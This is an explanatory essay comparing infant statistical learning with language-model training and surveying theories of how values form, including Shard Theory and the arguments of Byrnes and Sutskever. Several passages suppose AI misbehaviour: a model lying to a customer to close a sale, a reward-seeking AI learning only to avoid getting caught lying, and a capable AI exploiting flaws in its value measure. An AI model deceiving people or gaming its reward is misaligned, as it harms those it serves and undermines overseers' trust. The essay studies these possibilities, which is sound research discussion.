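# Infant statistical learning as an analogy for training AI models

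## What infants and language models learn from

In statistical learning, infants pick up regularities, such as which sounds tend to follow which, from exposure alone, without reward or correction. Psychologists have studied this for about thirty years, mostly to understand how babies begin to learn language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also start by picking up regularities, as developers train them to predict text, using more of it than any person could read. Because of this similarity, people often refer to infants in arguments about AI safety, where the concern is usually how models behave rather than how they learn language. This raises the question of whether infant learning tells us anything about what a model will come to value.

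A value, in this sense, is a lasting tendency to choose or refuse certain kinds of acts or outcomes, which is different from knowing what other people approve of. A con artist can know a great deal about honesty without valuing it. Similarly, a language model can write a good essay on why cruelty is wrong, but whether it values avoiding cruelty depends on what it does across many situations, including those where cruelty would get the task done.

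### How researchers find out what an infant has learned

In *Statistical learning*, Aslin and Saffran (2025) contrast statistical learning with reinforcement learning, in which actions that earn reward become more likely. They give the example of young female zebra finches, which hear their fathers sing. The females never produce the song and aren't rewarded for listening, yet months later they use what they learned to find mates of their own species. Exposure to the song therefore influences their choice of mate, but it supplies only the template. Their interest in finding a mate presumably comes from somewhere else.

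Human infants also learn much about speech just by listening. By twelve months they have learned the sound categories of their native language this way, and parents rarely correct a child's grammar. In the 1996 experiment that launched the field, eight-month-olds heard a few minutes of unbroken nonsense speech and could then tell its recurring "words" from the same syllables in new orders. Infants do get some feedback, though. Aslin and Saffran note that parents' responses to babbling can shape the sounds an infant makes.

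Eight-month-olds can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters show an event repeatedly until the infant habituates, meaning that its looking time drops to a preset level. Then they show two variations, one that fits what the infant has come to expect and one that doesn't. If infants look reliably longer at one, they must have told the two apart. In an experiment by Woodward, six-month-olds watched a hand reach for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the hand reached either for the same object in its new place or for the other object in the old place. Looking longer at the reach for the other object would suggest that the infants had registered the goal of the first reach and not merely its location. For speech, researchers often play a recording for as long as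 the infant looks toward a light or loudspeaker, and count that time as listening.

Infants sometimes look longer at what is new and sometimes at what is familiar. *ManyBabies 5* (2023) describes the most influential explanation, by Hunter and Ames: infants first prefer the familiar thing, then switch to the new one with more exposure, and they switch sooner if they are older or the material is simpler. The paper notes that nobody had tested this account rigorously and sets out a plan to do so with at least 1,280 infants. Without a firm prediction, a researcher can count a preference in either direction as learning. *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality* (2018), which used sequences of dog pictures, made no prediction about the direction, partly because earlier studies of rule learning had found both. A longer look also shows only that the infant noticed a difference,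 not that it likes what it is looking at or would choose it. Looking times alone are therefore much better evidence about what infants know than about what they value.

Exposure also never settles by itself what a learner should conclude. Any stream of sounds or images contains, as Aslin and Saffran put it, an infinite number of statistics that a learner might track. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, lay out the logic for grammar. The learner has to find the correct generalization h₀ in a set of candidates H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}, and the evidence, being finite and noisy, leaves many of the candidates standing. Whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well is its inductive bias. (The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument goes further and holds that children's bias about grammar must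 be inborn and specific to language.)

Every learner has an inductive bias. An infant's comes from its genes and what it has already learned, while a model's comes from the design of the network, the training procedure and, in later stages of training, what it learned in earlier ones. Inductive bias matters at least as much for learning values as for learning grammar. A child whose parents praise her for sharing could conclude that sharing is good, or that sharing is good when a parent is in the room, and for a while both conclusions will fit every case she has met.

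### How developers train a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, and comparisons with people often slide from one stage to another without notice.

Pretraining comes first. Software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes as short chunks such as common words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each possible next one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training pushes upward, on average over the whole collection:

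Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, xₜ for the token that actually came next, and x₍<ₜ₎ for everything before it. If a text reads "she thanked him for the gift", training adjusts the weights so that "gift" becomes a little more probable after "she thanked him for the". The formula counts every token equally, whether or not the text is true or kind.

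A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that in supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller body of text made up of dialogues in which a user asks for something and an assistant answers well.

Reinforcement learning also changes the rule. The model generates its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the grades come from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that this "reward model" scores well. In mathematics or programming, a grade can come from checking the result. The signal is often crude. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder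 of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution, and that the solution's score is then the training signal for every step.

Real training pipelines are more complicated than this outline. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it turned its pretrained model into separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains, each through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs, a process with no close parallel in childhood.

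Comparisons with infant statistical learning are nearly always about pretraining, since both happen without reward. When people talk about praising, scolding or rewarding a model, they usually mean reinforcement learning, while teaching by good example is most like supervised fine-tuning. Others compare pretraining to evolution instead, because it gives the model much of its character before anyone starts to teach it how to behave.

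Patel offered Sutskever two analogies for pretraining, the first fifteen or so years of a person's life and three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw some similarity in each, but he had already said, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training." One reason was the amount of data. Another was that a fifteen-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply. He thought evolution might supply something that text does not, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. One patient described from memory is weak evidence, but the case suggests that people, too, can have knowledge without being able to make decisions well. Sutskever left open whether pretraining could supply what the man was missing.

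### How much each one gets

Estimates of how many words children hear vary widely because researchers extrapolate from samples. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper bound at about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Where children hear little speech, the figure is nearer 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the same age. Yang and colleagues cite two other estimates for five-year-olds, 10 to 35 million and 15 to 55 million, which both fall within Frank's range. The lower estimate matches the 2 to 7 million words a year given in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a contest in which entrants train models on no more than 100 million words.

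Current models are trained on trillions of tokens. DeepSeek pretrained the two versions of V4 on 32 and 33 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model with a strong emphasis on Korean, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, reports about 10.5 trillion. Many companies keep their figures secret, so these may not be the largest. Thirty-three trillion tokens is about 550,000 times as much language as a child's 60 million words, and 5.5 million times as much as 6 million words.

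The amount of text in a token depends on the software that divides the text. Motif's software can merge several words into one token, and its developers calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other systems they compared. In ordinary English a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so converting tokens to words shrinks the ratios somewhat but leaves them in the hundreds of thousands or the millions.

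The two counts may not measure the same kind of thing. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning that the comparison may mislead, because people encounter language in a rich setting while text models get only the text. Some of the words a child hears probably also matter more than others. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives the example of words on television, which may matter less than words from a parent who is gesturing or looking at the same object as the child. It also notes that researchers who train small models on child-sized collections of text usually run through the text three to ten times, whereas the infant hears everything once, so the raw count understates the model's input.

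The trillions of tokens a language model trains on contain more moral argument, advice and confession than any child will ever hear. This text can plausibly give a model knowledge of human values and the concepts that go with it, but a learner's own values probably don't come simply from how much talk about right and wrong it takes in. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes a modest version of this point, saying that Claude will "draw on human concepts by default" because of the part human text plays in its training.

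### Same input, same process, same result

Someone who compares a model's training to a child's learning might mean that the two get the same input, learn by the same process, or reach the same result. These are separate claims, and each would support a different conclusion about values.

Infants and language models do not literally learn from the same input. The amounts differ by a factor of at least 100,000, and a text model gets none of the sights, sounds and conversation that come with a child's words. But both take in a great deal that humans produced, much of it about how humans treat one another. This is a reason to expect models to know what people approve of, but little reason to expect more than that, because two learners with different inductive biases can draw different conclusions from identical data.

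The claim that children and models learn by the same process would justify far more inferences. If models generalized as children do, then how a child generalizes from a few lessons about honesty would be evidence about what a model will do after training on a few thousand examples of honest answers. Aslin and Saffran lean toward this claim when they remark in passing that infants, like large language models, learn from every encounter. That is a fair description of training, but after developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

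More detailed evidence goes against a close match. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, treats each word as a bucket that fills by a drop each time the child hears it, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. An exponent, κ, describes how the drops change as the child grows. They stay the same size if κ is 1 and get bigger if it is above 1. Parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, gave average values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. Frank also trained models of the GPT-2 type, a small, early OpenAI design, on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found a κ of around 1.

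This is a statistical fit to parents' reports of what their children say, and a small GPT-2 differs greatly from a current model. Still, Frank gave the models child-sized amounts of child-directed speech and the difference remained, so the quantity of input can't fully explain it. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, similarly attributes children's advantage to how they learn from information rather than how much of it they get.

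Statistical learning helps infants find words in a stream of speech. If children come to care about fairness in some other way, such as through reward or an innate drive like pleasure in another person's approval, then we would learn little about values from comparing pretraining to statistical learning, even if the two matched in every detail.

The claim that children and models reach the same result doesn't depend on the other two claims. Models produce grammatical English after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of years, so very different ways of learning can produce much the same ability. Someone could accept every difference described so far and still expect a well-trained model to act decently. But the comparison with children then gives that expectation little support, and the evidence has to come from how models act, especially in situations unlike those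 in their training. The claim also needs to specify whether the result is knowledge or behavior, because a model could answer every exam question about right and wrong as thoughtful people would and still act quite differently from them outside an exam.

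## The view that children are evidence about how models acquire values

The best-known defense of the idea that models acquire values much as children do is *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of essays by AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner and their colleagues. It starts from the observation that human development is the only process anyone has watched produce highly intelligent agents who care about things in the world. A newborn wants milk and warmth. Twenty years later, the same person may care about her brother, honesty in business or a forest she has never visited, so something in those years must have produced these values.

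Pope and Turner favor this starting point because some people do care about others, so there is a mechanism to find, whereas nobody knows whether a given scheme for making an AI care about people can work. They reject evolution, one of the two analogies that Patel put to Sutskever. In their view, evolution never set anyone's values directly. It produced a way of learning, and each person's values developed from that and her own experiences. They think training a model is much more like a person growing up than like evolution.

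A common objection is that people behave well toward each other partly because they have roughly equal power, and that they treat animals, which have much less, rather badly. Defenders answer that parents have enormous power over small children and mostly love them, and that some people give up meat out of concern for animals. These examples show that human learning sometimes produces care for the weak, but not how to produce it reliably. Parents' love for their children is also a special case, since it's easy to see why natural selection would favor it.

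On the podcast AXRP in June 2023, Pope argued that the best way to give an AI human values is to have it form them, as far as possible, by the process that formed ours. He compared this to reproducing a painting. A photograph matches the colors more exactly, but a second painter will also reproduce things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. Human values probably have many such unmeasured features. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a camera is much easier to control than a painter. Pope replied that the analogy fails there because no rival method of building capable AI works well enough to correspond to the camera.

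### Why genes can't point at ideas

Turner argues that genes can't write human values directly into the brain. If they could, we might learn little about models from how children develop, because models have no genes. He begins with the example of a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows before training which weights will encode it, so nobody can write code beforehand that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

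A child's genes are in place before she has learned anything. Her concept of death forms years later, from stories, dead birds and funerals, in neurons whose location no gene could specify beforehand. Turner concludes that genes can't build a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and makes her afraid. By the same reasoning, they can't build one that detects thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status.

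Genes can wire circuits to the senses, however, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye or the tongue sit in much the same place in everyone. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces that takes input from the retina and triggers a reward. He infers that the inborn contribution to values is fairly simple, consisting of some circuits like this one, a reward system, and the brain's general layout and learning rules. In his view, caring about one's family has to come from these plus experience.

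Turner doubts that genes attach a reward to the concept of a person by targeting the spot in the brain where it usually forms. Human brains have similar layouts, which could make this possible, but people blind from birth develop a very different functional layout. A circuit that checked the usual spot would miss the concept in them, yet they still come to care about other people. Turner guessed that there was about a 4% chance that genes reach several such mental events, raised it to 8% after talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

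Imprinting is a bigger problem for his view. A newly hatched gosling has no concept of its mother, but it tends to follow a large moving object nearby, which is nearly always its mother. It then learns what she looks like in detail, and its attachment moves to the learned concept. Its genes don't have to specify where that concept will form. A rough proxy that picks out the right target at the right age is enough, and when it fails, the gosling follows a person instead.

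Another critic noted that living things regulated hunger and sought mates long before complex brains evolved. The critic argued that genes could therefore steer a brain through signals from inside the body, which carry much more information than raw sights and sounds. Turner largely agreed, but didn't see how this would make love of family easier to specify. He added that family may not be a hard case, since some relatives are usually close enough to see.

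These replies are consistent with Turner's narrow conclusion, because in each of them a crude signal starts the process and learning does the rest. But a simple circuit can still determine the outcome. If a baby finds smiles rewarding and a model doesn't, the two could have the same experiences and come to care about different things, even if the smile detector is simple. For this reason Steven Byrnes, a researcher who also thinks most of the brain learns from scratch, puts far more weight on innate drives. Turner's argument concerns what form the inborn part of human values can take and leaves open how much depends on it.

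### How a reward becomes a value

Pope and Turner try to explain how crude rewards produce values as specific as loyalty to an old friend. They propose that a person's values consist of "shards", influences on her decisions that become active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Berkeley research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. A woman tells a joke, her friend smiles, and seeing the smile triggers a reward. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend and the idea of telling the joke, along with similar thoughts. The next time the friend is nearby, those thoughts come more readily and push her toward spending time with him. After enough of these experiences, she develops a friendship shard.

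A value that forms this way is strongest in the circumstances where it formed. For example, Turner argues that people tend to care more about someone in front of them than about someone far away because most of the rewards that taught them to care came when the other person was present.

Learning without reward also has a part in the theory, because reward can attach a child's wants to things he has learned about through prediction. Pope and Turner describe a baby who has learned, through the reward of drinking juice, to grab any juice he can see. By predicting what he will see and feel next, he is also building up a picture of the room, including the parts behind him. One day he happens to turn around, sees the juice and drinks it. The reward also strengthens his tendency to turn around, specifically when he believes there is juice behind him.

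Turner also thinks people mostly don't want reward as such, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, and those thoughts were about things like juice or a friend. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if pressing it killed someone they loved. Turner expects trained models to be similar, so we can't tell what a model wants just from knowing what developers rewarded.

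He and his colleagues later looked for shards in a small network trained by reinforcement learning to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In some mazes, the network seemed to have competing goals of reaching the cheese and going to the right-hand side. When the researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with the cheese, the mouse ignored the cheese and went right. This is decent evidence that a trained network can have several goals, each active in certain situations. It's much weaker evidence about children, or about chatbots, which are far larger and learn mostly from text.

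Critics have also complained that the theory does little to explain how simple reflexes turn into shards that plan and bargain with one another almost like people. Turner has agreed that this gap is substantial.

### Values as concepts from language

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, built on these ideas in 2023, arguing that human values are primarily linguistic concepts. In his view, children learn these concepts without supervision from what the people around them say and do, and reward later ties the concepts to behavior.

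A child hears "that's not fair" at dinner, in the playground and in stories. In learning to predict how people talk, she forms a concept of fairness that is closely related to sharing and taking turns. At this stage she may know what fairness is without caring about it. But she already has warm feelings about words like "good" and "nice", and these feelings spread to the concepts that often appear with them. People also praise her when she shares and scold her when she grabs. Eventually the reward attaches to the concept of fairness itself, and she favors plans that seem fair to her, even in situations where nobody has ever praised her for being fair.

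Millidge thinks these concepts matter most when life is comfortable. Hunger and pain steer people strongly, but someone who is fed and safe gets little guidance from her innate rewards. She instead asks what she *should* do, and her answer comes largely from her culture. The spread of good feeling between neighboring concepts would also explain why people tend to hold the same sets of logically unconnected political opinions, and why propaganda can work by repetition alone.

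This version of the view draws the closest comparison between people and language models. If human values are mostly concepts that people learn from language, a model can learn them in pretraining, from much the same material and by a similar kind of learning. Reinforcement learning can then play the role that praise plays for a child. The comparison would be much weaker if human values depended mainly on parents and an inborn pleasure in smiles, since a model has neither. Millidge also sees an advantage for models, because developers needn't give them the innate drives that often lead people to act against the values they profess.

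He expected good concepts of human values to come almost automatically with more text and larger models, and he thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already had them. He was much less certain that reinforcement learning finds those concepts and makes a model care about them. It might instead train in something new that only resembles them. He also warned that a capable AI will search for actions that look good by its own internal measure of value, and that it can find ones that exploit flaws in the measure. He called the whole account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

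Millidge's account fits the values people profess better than the ones they have before they can talk. A baby who reaches for her mother rather than a stranger isn't using a concept from language, and neither is a dog that guards its owner. Millidge attributes these motives to innate reward and considers them only loosely connected to values. This partly reflects how he defines a value. If the term is used more broadly to mean a lasting tendency, the baby's attachment is also a value, and language accounts for a smaller share of human values than he suggests.

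### What the view predicts

A separate overview, also titled *Shard Theory*, describes the program's aim as explaining how the rewards a learner gets relate to the values it ends up with, in both people and models. Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, condensed the theory into nine claims, listed in the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* The two most relevant here are that a learner's values depend heavily on the path its learning takes and relatively little on how the learner is built, and that people can reliably shape its final values by changing what they reward and when.

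Together these claims imply that humans and AI models with broadly similar training experience should end up with a broadly similar range of values. Human upbringing doesn't produce identical people. Most adults care about others to some degree, a few hardly do, and a few devote their lives to helping them. Models should vary over roughly the same range, and should rarely end up with goals that no human would have.

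The prediction's plausibility depends on whether "experience" includes reward. A smile is a reward only to a learner that already finds smiles rewarding. If two learners have similar experience only when they also find the same things rewarding, the prediction is plausible, but it has little bearing on current models, whose rewards come from graders and automatic checks. If the same sights and words are enough, the prediction covers far more cases but is much harder to believe, because studies of twins and adopted children suggest that genetic differences matter a good deal even among people.

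Pope argued on AXRP that people and models were already alike in the ways that matter. In both, he said, most learning is predicting what comes next, and a small amount of reinforcement learning directs the result. He acknowledged that children get rewards from birth, while developers usually save them for the end of training. But he thought this difference was shrinking, and pointed to a then-recent experiment that used human preferences during pretraining.

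### Parents who have no theory of learning

Parents regularly raise decent children with no theory of how a child generalizes. One of Turner's critics drew a pessimistic lesson from this, though it might seem a simpler reason for optimism. He sarcastically imagined a parent relieved to have understood her child's inductive biases, as if passing on half her genes and raising the child in surroundings like her own were not enough. His point was that genes and surroundings account for nearly all of how the child turns out, and the parent's understanding for very little.

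Turner replied that parents understand more than they could put into words. A father who sees his son scowl while agreeing to clean his room for a snack predicts that the boy won't clean it once the snacks stop, which is a fairly good prediction of how the lesson will generalize. The critic accepted that deliberate effort has some effect, and guessed that parents who set out to raise piano lovers might succeed 35% of the time, compared with about 3% otherwise. But he thought children pick up most values without any such effort, for instance by copying adults who aren't paying attention to them. Turner conceded that deliberate parenting may not be the main factor, but added that AI developers have an advantage over parents because they control the learner's reward system.

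That control also means developers have to design a model's reward system, which parents never have to do for a child. A child is born with a working one, nearly the same as the one her parents grew up with. Searching for a design that leads to good values looks more like what evolution did than like raising a child. Pope's advice to copy the process that formed human values runs into the same difficulty, because the innate rewards are part of that process and nobody has a complete list of them.

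### How the authors' views have changed

Turner still holds the view, but is less confident about how it applies to language models. In October 2024, when he was at Google DeepMind, he wrote that he thought shard theory was "broadly correct" but wished he had called it a frame instead of a theory and stated its claims more precisely. He also thought it fit chatbots less naturally than AI agents, because it's harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be.

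In January 2025 Turner reported that one of his predictions had failed. He had expected language models to have something like a truthful mode, which researchers could strengthen by adding a pattern of activity inside the network. The method raised scores on a test of truthfulness by more than 10% with an early version of Google's Gemini 1.5. With a later version it did no better than carefully written instructions, and the team dropped the project. Turner counted the result as slight evidence against shard theory.

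Models that reason at length before they answer raise a further doubt. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well but expects it to fail for more intelligent ones. A system that reflects on its own goals could let one goal override the others. It could also form an accurate concept of reward and pursue reward for its own sake, which Turner says learners don't usually do. The contributor notes that some people come close to this when they organize their lives around fun and excitement.

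## The view that models will generalize values differently because they lack what children have

Many AI safety researchers accept that children learn most of their values, but doubt that a model would acquire the same values from similar lessons. They have at least three separate reasons. Suppose a company trains a model to be honest, and the model later lies to a customer to close a sale. Steven Byrnes's work suggests that the model lacks the built-in feelings that make honesty matter to people even when lying would benefit them. Ilya Sutskever's remarks suggest that the model did learn to be honest, but too narrowly to apply it to sales. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would suspect that training produced some other tendency that only looked like honesty at the time.

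These explanations lead to different remedies. Byrnes is trying to design better rewards, and Sutskever's company is looking for a learning method that generalizes better. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers should stop trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part, mostly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, can do little at birth but gradually builds a picture of the world and makes plans. The steering part, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes much less during life and determines what feels good or bad. People and squirrels have broadly similar learning parts, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, largely because their steering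 parts reward different things.

The steering part has no concept of a colleague or a reputation, yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. This is the same puzzle that led Turner to conclude that genes can't point at ideas. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits he calls thought assessors, each of which learns to predict one reaction of the steering part, such as crying or getting goosebumps, from whatever the person is thinking. A baby laughs when she senses a little danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles her. Her genes only have to specify this simple reaction. The assessor for laughter learns which thoughts come before laughing, and over the years these come to include awkward moments and jokes.

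The assessors also explain how a feeling can last when its cause is out of sight. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a large spider. Genes can build a crude detector for a spider that someone sees, but not for one she only knows is in the room. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, she would learn to just close her eyes. But an assessor has learned to connect thoughts of spiders with the bad feeling, so the feeling continues and she leaves the room. Byrnes thinks people can feel distress about a friend suffering far away for the same reason.

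Some evidence from animals fits this picture. When a young songbird practices, certain neurons signal how close each note comes to a song it has memorized, so a reward can depend on something the bird has learned. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the mouse to seek company. These findings make inborn social rewards quite plausible, but they don't show that people have the thought assessors Byrnes describes. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to his theory but calls its details far from validated.

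### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes traces much of human social life to two rewards. Sympathy reward makes it feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when she seems to be suffering. Approval reward is the special case where the friend is thinking about you, so it feels good when she is pleased with you and bad when she is angry with you. He also describes versions for enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights, but he would leave those out of an AI.

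Sympathy reward makes another person's pain unpleasant, and looking away can relieve that feeling as effectively as helping. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, a motive that comes from approval reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he warns that a very capable AI with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval reward counteracts this because it leads people to respect what others want and to take pride in being honest.

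He isn't sure this would work in an AI much more powerful than the people around it. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, and an AI that could lie without risk of being caught might have nothing to hold it back. But people sometimes care how they would look even to a cartoon character, which can't catch them lying. His doubt is close to the objection that people treat each other well because they have roughly equal power. If that objection is right, even a perfect copy of a child's drives might not be enough to make an AI keep its values.

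### The model that isn't hungry

Viteri argued in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training data and training procedure shape how a capable AI turns out more than its hardware and algorithms do. He imagined raising an AI in a loving family, with other children to play with. Byrnes replied that an upbringing only works on a learner that responds to it in the right way. He imagined a chess program that wanders the family home until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. Most children, by contrast, want to play together and rarely have to be made to.

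Byrnes's best example is hunger. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but a model trained to predict what comes next in recordings of family life will say it when people usually say it. If programmers gave the model an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, which wouldn't help it predict the recordings. The same should apply to a model trained on text. When it writes "I'm worried about you", this may only mean that a person would probably have written those words there.

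This is a good reason not to treat a pretrained model's words as reports of its own drives. It is a weaker reason to expect the model to behave badly, because a system that reliably does what a kind person would do next will mostly do kind things. The example also covers only training by prediction. If developers rewarded a robot for asking to recharge when its battery was low, it would learn to track its battery level.

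Training on human ratings looks a little like approval reward, but a child can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered, while a rating depends only on what the rater notices. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that a system that searches hard for reward will therefore turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

### How far Byrnes's argument reaches language models

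Byrnes mainly worries about a future "brain-like" AI that would keep learning from reward and plan how to get what it wants. He expects such an AI to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it, because it would look for whatever actions achieve its goals, and cheating often works. He thinks present language models aren't ruthless because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. The hunger example then helps explain why these models behave as well as they do, since they tend to say and do what a person would.

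This exemption depends on how developers train the models. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence that abilities come mostly from pretraining may soon be outdated. Byrnes thinks the argument applies somewhat more to recent models than to earlier ones. It therefore applies partly to current models, and how strongly depends on how much reinforcement learning has changed what they learned by imitation.

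The commenter also suggested that a model might keep humanlike goals as it became more capable, because it started by imitating people. The people who invented writing were pursuing goals too, and their social instincts kept them from being ruthless. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, inventing new science. He thinks new ideas would have to be kept or discarded based on whether they achieved their aims, and that the influence of pretraining would gradually fade. That is possible, but humanlike values could also affect which aims the models pursued, and nobody has run anything like this experiment.

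In an interview in early 2026, the podcaster Liron Shapira told Byrnes that coding agents had made him slightly less pessimistic. Shapira had expected AIs to tend to go to dangerous extremes even on simple tasks, but the agents did their work and stopped. Byrnes replied that he expected more powerful AIs to have a different disposition because they would work differently. He may be right, but this also makes good behavior by present models weak evidence for or against his main prediction.

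His argument suggests that as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training, models should become more willing to deceive people when it raises their score, unless the rewards themselves discourage it. Researchers can test this now. Models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would count against him if they kept passing up lies that would raise their score, even when they had good reason to think nobody would find out.

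Concern for others would also count against Byrnes's view if it could develop without a special drive, as Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). In conversation with Patel, Sutskever similarly suggested that people feel empathy because they use the same brain circuits to understand others as to understand themselves. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about somewhat similar things, such as tofu and feta. He argues that because your friend's stubbed toe doesn't hurt your own foot, you should learn not to mind it without some further reward.

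*Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, challenges the theory that people inherit special mechanisms for following norms, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution. Studies of infants who help strangers are also relevant to whether social motives are inborn, although even a young infant has already had months of care and attention.

### Sutskever on generalization

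Sutskever's argument is about how well models learn, regardless of what they are rewarded for. In November 2025 he told Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also imagined two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does very well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so.

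Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. He remembers that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, and people still learn them reliably and from far fewer examples than a model needs. He concludes that inborn knowledge can't explain the whole difference, and that people probably have a better general method of learning.

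This is a reasonable inference, but mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as reasoning about space and quantity. People have also spent centuries developing notation and lessons that suit human minds. Some of the advantage may also come from built-in rewards. Sutskever points out that a teenager learning to drive can tell how badly she is doing without a teacher's feedback, and he suspects that evolved emotions help shape this sense. To that extent, his argument overlaps with Byrnes's.

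Sutskever then suggested that giving AI good values might be partly a problem of generalization. He said that an AI's ability to learn human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile, and asked whether both were cases of unreliable generalization, a question he said nobody could yet answer. A child whose mother tells her not to read her sister's diary will usually realize that her sister's letters are private too, but a model that generalized poorly might leave the diary alone and still read the letters.

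But better generalization wouldn't by itself produce good values. A girl whose mother objects to her reading her sister's things could conclude that she should read them only when nobody is home, just as a child can learn to share only when a parent is in the room. That rule also covers new cases, so something has to make her care about her sister's privacy as well as her mother's reactions.

Sutskever's remarks suggest that models might lack children's social desires, such as wanting other people to think well of them. He feels strongly that evolution built these desires in, but he doesn't know how. He ran into the same difficulty as Turner, since no sense organ detects good standing in a community.

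He also shared Turner's doubt that genes attach a reward to a fixed place in the brain. As further evidence, he noted that when surgeons remove half of a child's brain, the usual regions still develop in the remaining half. Byrnes's thought assessors are one proposal for how evolution could have made social desires inborn. But if they are inborn, people's good values are weaker evidence for the power of generalization, since a model without them could learn as well as a child does and still not care what anyone thinks of it.

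If Sutskever is right, a model's values will fail unevenly, mostly in unfamiliar situations, and will become more reliable as models get better at generalizing. It would count against his view if models learned new skills as quickly and dependably as people do but their values still failed as often as before. That result would surprise Byrnes less, because he thinks an AI that learns well from the wrong rewards is more dangerous.

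### Whether models still generalize poorly

Models have improved a great deal since Sutskever made these remarks. A few months later, Shapira said that a coding agent could finish in half an hour a job that would have taken him a weekend. Byrnes admitted that he was somewhat surprised by what language models could do, but still expected them to struggle with problems unlike anything in their training data. By late 2026, models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, whose solutions can't have been in their training data. In mathematics at least, they can clearly go well beyond what people have already written. The coding model that swaps one bug for another no longer represents the best systems well.

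But Sutskever was talking mainly about how models learn, rather than what they can do. Patel had already remarked that models were better than the average person at mathematics and coding, and Sutskever argued that people needed much less practice to become good at them. This still seems true, since models train on much more language than a child hears. The models' success in mathematics could come from better generalization, much more practice, or both.

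Developers can give a model almost unlimited practice with clear feedback in mathematics and coding, because a program can check a proof or run code. No program can check in the same way whether a model was considerate. Sutskever's broad claim that models generalize dramatically worse than people now looks too strong, but his worry about values could still be right, because good results in mathematics are only weak evidence against it.

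### Yudkowsky and Soares on strange drives

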